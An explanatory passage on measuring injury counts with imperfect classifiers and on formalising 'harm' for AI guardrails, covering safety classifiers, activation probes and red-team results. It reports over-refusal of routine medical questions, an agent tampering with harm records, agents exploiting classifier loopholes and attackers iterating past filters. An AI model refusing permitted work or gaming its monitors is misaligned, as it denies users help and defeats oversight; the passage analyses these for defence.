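| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the human process, even though that process included automatic consistency checks and reviews at state and national level.

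A program can do better than the people whose work it learned from because it learned from many of them. If one coder in ten picks the wrong code for a slip on a wet floor, the other nine outweigh the mistake. But if most coders make the same mistake, the program learns it as the correct answer.

Many of the errors were between similar codes. When Measure grouped the codes into broader categories, the network's accuracy on events rose from 69.8% to 86.7%. Totals for broad categories, such as all falls, are therefore more reliable than totals for one kind of fall. The network did worse on rare codes. It got only 54 out of 100 for the nature of the injury on a score that weights every code equally, so the 91.1% may not apply to an unusual injury.

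Even the experts agreed with one another only 70.4% of the time on average. Some narratives have no clear answer, and better software would not help with them. One, for example, gives the worker's job as "firefighter/paramedic", but the classification has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics.

### Records that still go to people

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, the bureau's program assigned 26% of occupation codes in 2014 and about 85% of all codes by 2019. In 2020, employers reported 428,700 respiratory illnesses, up from 10,800 the year before. The program had not been trained on any Covid-19 cases, so the bureau sent every narrative that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to a person. It later added those cases to the training data, and the program assigned about 92% of codes for 2021 and 2022.

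The share of codes assigned automatically fell again, to 81%, for the 2023 survey, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted a new classification of injuries. The staff had to translate the old training labels into the new codes, and some labels had no exact equivalent. The bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* shows that the program's share of codes for the nature of the injury dropped from 95% to 72%. In a filing about the survey, the bureau reported a partial recovery to 84% while it was still collecting data for 2024.

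These percentages measure how often the program was confident enough to assign a code, not how often the code was correct. The accuracy test used an earlier network and classification, so its results may not hold for the current program. The bureau's staff are supposed to review the automatic codes, and Measure recommends holding back a sample of cases to keep testing the program.

### Correcting the total

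In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for totals from an imperfect test. Say a language model reads 10,000 crash narratives and flags 8% of them as injury crashes. Let p be the true rate, Se the model's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The flagged records consist of real injury crashes that the model caught and harmless crashes that it flagged by mistake, so the observed rate q is:

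q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97, p is 0.05 / 0.82, or about 6.1%. If the specificity is 0.95 instead, p is 0.03 / 0.80, or 3.75%. In counts:

| Specificity | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Estimated injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 800 | 518 | 282 | 91 | 610 |
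| 0.95 | 800 | 319 | 481 | 56 | 375 |

Changing the specificity by two percentage points reduces the estimate by nearly two fifths, because most crashes in the set are harmless. Raising the sensitivity by five points, from 0.85 to 0.90, would lower the 6.1% estimate only to about 5.7%.

The specificity therefore has to come from a large test. If a tester measured the 0.97 on 300 harmless crashes, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.944 and 0.984, and the corrected injury rate between about 3% and 8%. Running the model on a million more narratives would not narrow this range. If the specificity were below 0.92, the formula would give a negative number of injuries, which would mean the error rates from the test do not apply to these records.

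Changing the software can also make it look as if safety has changed. Suppose 5% of crashes cause injuries every year, and a new model raises specificity from 0.95 to 0.97. The share of flagged crashes falls from 9.0% to 7.1%. Without the correction, a newspaper could report that injury crashes had dropped by a fifth.

Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes is the same formula with Sp set to 1, which reduces it to q / Se, with a sensitivity (Se) of 0.68. This assumes that the police never record an injury that did not happen, which is doubtful because officers can record a "possible injury" for someone who turns out to be unhurt. Such cases would make the corrected human rate too high.

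Jang used a related correction for single-vehicle crashes, multiplying the model's count by its precision divided by its recall. The model found all 59 such crashes in the reference data but flagged about 70 in total, so the correction reduced its counts by about 16%. This simpler version works only if the new records contain about the same mix of crashes as the test.

### Estimating errors without a reference standard

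All these corrections need someone to establish the right answers for a test set. The bureau had national reviewers who could settle disagreements between its experts, but sometimes nobody has that authority, or the experts are no more reliable than the people they are checking.

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method for such cases. Their example was a group of five anaesthetists who had judged how fit 45 patients were for a general anaesthetic. The method assumes that each patient belongs to one true category, which nobody observes, and that each rater has their own confusion matrix. It then works in a loop:

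1. Guess the true categories, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each rater's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each category for each patient, giving more weight to reliable raters.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The result can differ from the majority's answer. Suppose that half of a set of crashes caused injuries, and that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first rater says a crash caused an injury, and the other two say it didn't. If their errors are independent, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 when there was an injury and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 when there wasn't, so the first rater has an 80% chance of being right.

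Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that even two tests can be enough to estimate their error rates, if researchers apply both to two populations with different base rates. They used two skin tests for tuberculosis. In one population, each person is positive on both tests, on the first only, on the second only, or on neither. The shares of people in these four groups add up to 1, so only three are independent. The five unknowns are the base rate and each test's sensitivity and specificity. If the tests have the same error rates in both populations, the second population adds three independent shares but only one unknown, its base rate, which gives six independent shares for six unknowns.

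The base rates have to differ, because otherwise the second population only repeats the information from the first. The two tests' errors also have to be independent given the truth. With this assumption, the share of people in population i who test positive on both is:

pᵢ·Se₁·Se₂ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

The equations always have a second solution, with "ill" and "healthy" swapped, just as the driving network could swap pedestrians and red lights. Researchers rule out the second solution by assuming that the tests do better than chance.

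### Agreement on the wrong thing

Both methods look for a hidden division of the records that explains how often the raters agree, without using the meaning of "injury". If the raters all miss the same kinds of injury, the division the methods find is not the one the researchers wanted.

Suppose that the crash narratives leave out the injury in 75 of 1,000 injury crashes, about the proportion Jang found. Two language models read the narratives in two cities. Each catches 95% of the injuries that the text mentions, independently of the other, and treats the 75 narratives that omit the injury like those of harmless crashes. Hui and Walter's equations would fit the data perfectly and give each model a sensitivity of 95%, with a total of 925 injury crashes. Both figures are correct for "the narrative mentions an injury", but for injuries themselves the sensitivity is about 88% and the total is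 1,000. Hospital records could reveal the missing 75, because they don't depend on what the company wrote.

Psychiatric cases may be missing because of a decision about what "injury" means. Suppose 1,000 bank clerks have been through armed robberies. A hundred have cuts or broken bones, and another 80 have no physical injury but develop post-traumatic stress disorder. A police officer, an employer and a language model all check only for physical injuries, so they flag the same hundred clerks, apart from a few random errors. A psychiatrist also counts the stress disorder as an injury and flags all 180.

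Dawid and Skene's method would probably adopt the division shared by three of the four raters. It would put the total at about 100 and treat the psychiatrist as a careless rater who raises false alarms for 80 of the 900 uninjured clerks. If three psychiatrists and one police officer rated the same clerks, it would put the total at about 180 and estimate that the officer misses 44% of injuries. Using three categories instead of two might separate the 80 from the rest, but the researchers would still have to decide whether to count them as injured.

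In 1997, the House of Lords confirmed that "bodily harm" in English criminal law includes recognised psychiatric illness. It was ruling on appeals by two men who had harassed women, one of them by making silent telephone calls. Fear or distress alone does not count as bodily harm.

In American workplace records, the general definition of an injury or illness is "an abnormal condition or disorder", which could easily cover the 80 clerks. But the bureau's examples of injuries are all physical: cuts, fractures, sprains and amputations. Under a separate federal rule, an employer normally records a mental illness only if the worker volunteers an opinion from a qualified health professional that it is work-related. So a clerk who stays home for a month after a robbery and keeps the diagnosis private is missing from the total, and the software that codes the narratives never receives a narrative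 about her.

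## Rules for AI systems that mention harm or weapons

An AI system with a rule against causing harm has to apply the word "harm" before anything has gone wrong, often to actions that nobody has labelled. A statistician, by contrast, can decide later that post-traumatic stress counts as an injury and correct last year's total. Some researchers hope to prove that such an AI system will follow its rule. AI companies already use classifiers to enforce a narrower rule against their models helping anyone make a biological or chemical weapon.

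### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that powerful AI systems should have to meet strict safety standards, as aircraft and nuclear power stations do. It proposes that each system have a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

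For the household robot, the world model might predict what Ana does with each object she receives. The specification might require that the robot's chance of injuring her stay below one in 100,000 a year. The verifier would calculate an upper limit on that chance and compare it with the one-in-100,000 threshold.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a specification that a system never take an action that may plausibly harm a human. Formalizing it requires mathematical definitions of harm and causation, and they admit that neither is easy to write. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, and they think collective deliberation should ideally set the acceptable level of risk. The verifier takes the resulting specification as given, just as the Markov-chain proofs about cars took "pedestrian" as given.

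Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests alone because testers can miss serious failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users got round its safety measures within a day. The researchers compare this with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade. Better theory has since cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. However, people disagree about whether something is harmful, but not about whether a bridge has collapsed.

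### Harm as a yes-or-no variable

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues work out what a verifier could prove if nobody knows the correct world model. They represent harm as a variable H that is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Each candidate theory of the world gives a probability that H will be 1 after a given action. Bayes' rule updates how plausible each theory is as data comes in.

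Suppose the robot is considering whether to hand Ana a potato peeler, and has three theories about what she will do. (The numbers are invented.)

| Theory | Plausibility after the data so far | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| She peels potatoes carefully | 90% | 1% |
| She peels potatoes carelessly | 8% | 5% |
| She attacks her brother with it | 2% | 60% |

The average, weighted by plausibility, is 2.5%, which is far too low if the third theory is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most worrying theory that is still plausible enough to take seriously. They rank the theories from most to least plausible and choose a small number α. They keep a theory if its plausibility is at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With α at 5%, the robot keeps the first two theories and uses a risk estimate of 5%. With α at 1%, it keeps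 all three and uses 60%.

The bound is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every action at every time:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept

The bound has two main premises. The true theory must be among the candidates and have some plausibility before any data arrives, and α must be smaller than that initial plausibility times δ, the accepted chance that the bound fails. If the three theories began as equally plausible and the designers accept a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 1.7%. So the robot must consider the attack on the brother, and it keeps the peeler.

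A realistic system would need far more theories. With 1,000 theories that start out equally plausible, α has to be below one in 20,000, and a single far-fetched theory can block an action. The researchers tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes if it pays out too much. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward.

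The theorem holds whatever H stands for, so it cannot ensure that H stands for harm. The researchers describe two theories that differ only in whether H is 1 when harm has occurred or when someone or something has recorded harm. While the records are accurate, no data can favour either theory. If the records are ever wrong, the data will favour the second theory, because the data consists of records. This is the disjunction problem again, and here a capable agent has a reason to exploit it, since it could tamper with the records instead of avoiding harm.

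If α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories until the first failure. If the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But this works only if somebody has included a theory that represents real harm. Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work to build a process that generates data about harm and to turn safety rules written in ordinary language into a variable like H.

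### An event that the designers choose

A later proposal is meant to remove the agent's reason for tampering. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. A separate guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a harmful event H, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

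Here H is an event that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. The researchers say that whether the designers have chosen the right event is an important and very difficult question, but outside the scope of their work. They add that a definition of harm that could withstand a system optimising against it would arguably already solve the alignment problem, that is, how to make AI systems do what people intend.

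Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that lets the risk of H rise too far despite the guardrail:

Pr(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

To define R, the researchers sort the possible untrained predictors into groups with similar scores on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The theorem assumes that C is finite. To argue that R is tiny, the researchers imagine a chatbot that could cause H only by getting 100 safety judgments wrong for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They concede that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

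The argument covers only harms that require many coordinated errors, so it doesn't cover handing one knife to one child, which requires a single error. Small increases in risk can also compound. If each released answer raises the odds of H by 10%, just within the guardrail's limit, 100 answers can raise odds of one in a million to about 1.4%. The researchers therefore have to assume separately that the whole series of answers is safe enough when the predictor is honest.

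### Whether anyone can specify harm completely

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can be complete. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain we are, before consulting any rule, about whether an action is harmful. (This H is not the harm variable.) The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that the specification always leaves some:

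I(O; I) < H(O)

The proof is by contradiction. A perfect specification would lack nothing, but true harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks.

But the first step assumes the conclusion. Suppose the only harmful thing a toy train can do is enter a tunnel on a red signal. That fact is external to any rulebook, yet the rule "do not enter on red" captures it completely. Something can be outside a specification and still be possible to specify. The theorem applies to harm only if harm contains something that every specification omits, and the proof gives no independent reason to believe this.

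Young's better reason, given elsewhere in the paper, is that people mean different things by "harm". Some count only physical injury, while others include distress or financial loss, so no single set of labels can match everyone's use of the word. A hospital that must treat either five moderately injured patients or one severely injured patient also cannot minimise harm until someone decides how to compare the injuries. In a later summary, Young (2025, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*) restricts the claim to an "external, ambiguous concept", which is plausible because of the ambiguity.

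Even if every specification is incomplete, it doesn't follow that every system is unsafe. Young proposes I(O; I) / H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values meaning a better aligned system. Take 100,000 possible actions, of which 100 are harmful, and compare three invented rules:

| Rule | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | Young's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks all 100 harmful actions and 9,900 others | 0 | 9,900 | 0.29 |
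| Blocks 99 harmful actions and nothing else | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Blocks every harmless action and allows every harmful one | 100 | 99,900 | 1.00 |

The rule that prevents all the harm gets the lowest score, because it is a poor guide to which blocked actions were harmful. The rule that is always wrong gets a perfect score, because reversing its verdicts gives the right answers. A safety rule must cover all harm but doesn't need to match it exactly, and designers can often achieve this by blocking too much. In later work, Young turns to physical limits that hold whatever the software does. For example, a lock on a knife drawer works without a definition of harm, although a parent still has to decide what goes in the drawer.

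The meaning of such words also changes over time. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from the safety engineering definition of a safe system as one without unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli find that writers on AI now also use "safety" for systemic injustice, threats to human survival, and milder effects on mental wellbeing. They don't say whether this is an improvement. For a tester, this means that a filter can stop matching its own rule even if the requests it receives stay the same, because people have changed which requests they would label harmful.

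### Proofs about a model of the world

Other critics accept the specification but doubt the world model, because a proof is about symbols. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they checked for programming errors, not for a faulty transistor or problems during the descent through the atmosphere. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, the critics argue, someone would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body, which is far beyond current biology. A buyer would also need to know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

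Defenders reply that a narrower proof would be enough. For example, a DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it will never make any sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens. Engineers can design machines so that such proofs are possible, and can make the machines reject any uncertain case. The guarantee would hold only under stated assumptions, like any other engineering result.

Formal methods can help with rules about harm when "harmful" is replaced by a condition that a computer can check, such as whether a biological sequence is on a list of dangerous ones. The proof then covers the list, but biologists still have to decide what belongs on it, and a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed would pass.

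Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules, involves the same substitution. A car that follows the rules provably causes no accidents, as long as its sensors work and other road users behave reasonably. If a toddler runs out from behind a van, the car may hit the child without "causing" the accident as the proof defines it. Parents who ask whether a car is safe probably want to know how likely it is to hit their child, whoever is to blame.

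### Easy labels and hard cases

Designers who can't write a definition may also fail to teach one with clear examples. Suppose every weapon in the household robot's training set is sharp and metal, and every harmless object is blunt and wooden. "Sharp" and "metal" both fit every label. The two rules classify a ceramic knife and a steel spoon differently, and the labels don't determine which rule is right. Reasoning shortcuts arise in the same way.

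If two definitions agree on all the labelled cases and disagree on a new one, no method that relies on the labels alone can guarantee the right answer. A robot that must never treat a weapon as harmless has to refuse both the ceramic knife and the steel spoon. A guardrail like the one in Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper would do this if both definitions were among its theories. One steel spoon labelled harmless would then rule out "metal" as the definition.

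Classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs very well, which this reasoning would seem to rule out. They succeed because their training favours some patterns over others, and those are often the patterns people had in mind. That is a good reason to expect the right answer for an ordinary cat, but it isn't a guarantee, and it is weakest for cases unlike any in the training data.

In one example from this debate, a surgical robot could turn a dog's body into its exact mirror image. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer use the molecules in ordinary food. But a mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To distinguish the changes that matter, the robot would need information about what people value in dogs and diamonds, which labels for ordinary healthy dogs don't contain.

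A classifier cannot learn more about what people mean by "weapon" or "injury" by labelling slightly harder cases and training on its own answers, because the new labels follow from the old ones and from the classifier's existing tendencies. Mistakes also build up. If each round of labelling independently has a 99% chance of being free of errors, the chance that 100 rounds are all free of errors is about 37%.

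### Filters trained from a written list

Companies that run language models have to act without a complete definition of harm. To stop their models from helping with biological or chemical weapons, they use filters that check users' prompts and the model's responses. A common method starts from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. A language model generates example conversations from the list, and the developers train a classifier on them.

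*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, introduced Anthropic's version. The instructions for one of its classifiers describe the target as information that "could be useful for causing widespread harm via chemical weapons" and tell the classifier to use its best judgment. Both "useful" and "widespread" require judgment. Even a school chemistry textbook, for example, is of some use to almost any chemist. The instructions for checking answers also cover any encrypted message, whatever it contains, so the forbidden category is deliberately wider than harm, as it was with the rule that blocked 9,900 harmless actions.

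Other developers' lists go well beyond weapons of mass destruction. The list for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter anyone can download, includes nuclear weapons, fraud, hate speech and "acquiring or modifying means for physical violence". Read literally, the last item covers buying a kitchen knife. In practice, the generated examples determine whether the filter counts such a purchase, so whoever checks those examples has more influence over the filter than the wording of the list suggests.

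Anthropic's first system used separate filters for requests and answers. An answer such as "yes, but twice as much" means little without its question, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with one that reads both together. This worked better but used about 50% more computing. They then put a lighter filter in front of it, which uses about a third as much computing per conversation and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10%. If the combined filter uses one unit of computing per conversation, then for every 100 conversations the lighter filter uses about 33 units and the combined filter uses about 10, so the lighter one accounts for about 77% of the total.

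### Filters that read the policy each time

A developer who trains a filter from a list has to retrain it when the list changes. A language model can instead read the policy along with each request and decide whether the request breaks it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested such filters at Google DeepMind. They studied cyberattacks rather than biological or chemical weapons, but the difficulty is similar. Requests from attackers closely resemble requests from people defending their own computers, much as a dagger resembles a carving knife.

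Three Gemini models received a fixed set of instructions, and trying eight other versions made no significant difference. Changing the instructions takes minutes, much less time than training. But an error rate measured with one version may not hold for another, so every policy change needs a new test. Checking each request with a model as capable as the one it protects could also double the cost.

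### Probes on a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that avoids most of this computation by reusing work the protected model has already done. Its input is the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the model computes for each piece of a request. The simplest version multiplies each number in a vector by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for that piece. It then averages the scores over the whole request and flags the request if the average exceeds a cut-off.

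A probe finds a pattern in the protected model's internal activity that goes with a label. The labels still come from people or from another model, so the probe doesn't show what the protected model itself treats as harmful. In Cunningham and colleagues' training data, each label applies to a whole conversation, and the probe has to learn which parts matter. They average the scores over a moving window of text so that one odd word can't get a whole conversation flagged.

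Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests failed on long ones. Probes that average over a long document can miss the one passage that matters, and another common design raised too many false alarms on long texts. Training on long requests would have cost more than ten times as much. They designed probes that use the highest score in the text instead of averaging, and these did better on long requests without being trained on any.

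If a request is judged by its highest-scoring passage, a longer request is more likely to cause a false alarm because it has more passages that could score too high. If each passage has an independent one in 100,000 chance of scoring too high, a request of ten passages causes a false alarm 0.01% of the time, and one of 10,000 passages does so 9.5% of the time. The researchers included ordinary long requests in their tests partly for this reason.

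Their best probes were about as accurate as the larger Gemini models acting as filters, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A combined system, in which the probe decided the clear cases and a language model decided the other 8%, was more accurate still, though the margins of error were wide. These comparisons depend on the researchers' choice of score, which combined false alarms and misses and gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless requests.

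Cunningham and colleagues also found that probes and ordinary filters tend to make different mistakes, so they used both. Their final system runs a probe on every conversation and sends the suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate filter. It uses less than a fortieth of the compute needed by the single filter that reads requests and answers together.

### Refusals of harmless requests

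Anthropic's first system would have refused 0.38% of conversations with its models. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of real conversations in a test where it blocked none. In ten million conversations, that would be 5,000 refusals instead of 38,000. Almost all of these refusals would probably be mistakes, because very few people are trying to make a weapon.

An average over all conversations can also hide a heavy burden on a few people. Suppose that 1% of conversations are about medicine or biology, and that a filter refuses 5% of those and nothing else. Its overall refusal rate is only 0.05%, but a doctor who asks 20 medical questions a day will get a refusal about once a day.

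*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports a test, run outside Anthropic, in which the model refused many routine medical questions, including standard cases of inherited metabolic disease and exam questions on anatomy and physiology. Anthropic reports that its safeguards affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the refusal rate in the test was well above that. The researchers could see only the model's answers, so they couldn't tell whether the biology filter was responsible. Either the filter was acting far outside its stated purpose, or the refusals came from something Anthropic hasn't publicly described.

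### Searching for the mistakes

The refusal rate in ordinary conversations is a fair guide to what ordinary users will experience. The rate of missed weapons requests is a less reliable guide to misuse, because people who want help with a weapon don't send a random sample of requests. They can try again after a refusal, learn from it, and share whatever works.

If a filter misses 0.1% of dangerous requests, and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Someone who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer attempts. The 0.1% is an average over the requests in a test, but this person needs to find only one request that the filter misses, however rare such requests are in normal use.

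A second filter helps less than multiplying the two error rates suggests. Multiplying them is valid only if the filters fail independently, which may be true for ordinary requests but isn't when someone searches for requests that get past both.

An AI system can select a classifier's mistakes without intending to. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 plans, 100 of them harmful, and screens them with a classifier that misses 1% of harmful plans. On average, one harmful plan gets through. If the harmful plans also have the highest expected profit, and the agent picks the most profitable plan that the classifier allows, it will carry out a harmful plan whenever at least one gets through. If the classifier's errors are independent, this happens 63% of the time.

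The exploding gambling machine has the same structure, since the actions with the highest rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion. For larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated the risk of most actions, so its estimates appeared cautious on average. But it usually underestimated the risk when an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. According to Bengio and colleagues, how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the system that estimates its risks is an open problem.

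More data from ordinary use would not solve this. The statistical methods that gave limits for cars and aircraft assume that future inputs resemble past ones, and a person or agent searching for mistakes deliberately breaks that assumption. A laboratory can pay people to search for mistakes and measure how much effort they need to find them. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight questions about weapons. They counted a serious failure whenever a single technique got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the relevant detail that a model without filters would give. Language models wrote the marking schemes and graded the answers, so they supplied the reference standard.

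| System | Testers' queries | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap filter first, better filter second | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The second system's failure rate is about half the first's, but that estimate is based on only two failures. At the first system's rate, the testers would have found about four, with roughly a one in five chance of finding two or fewer by luck. Techniques that worked on all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find for the first system, while the only one found for the second took 100 hours, which is a further sign of improvement.

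In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody has found a technique that gets fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system, which includes probes. Kramár and colleagues are less optimistic about their own probes, which did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

Results like these depend on who does the testing and what tools they use. No tester in Anthropic's paid programme found a technique that worked on every question for the system in the last row of the table, but experts outside the programme did, after considerable effort and with automated tools.
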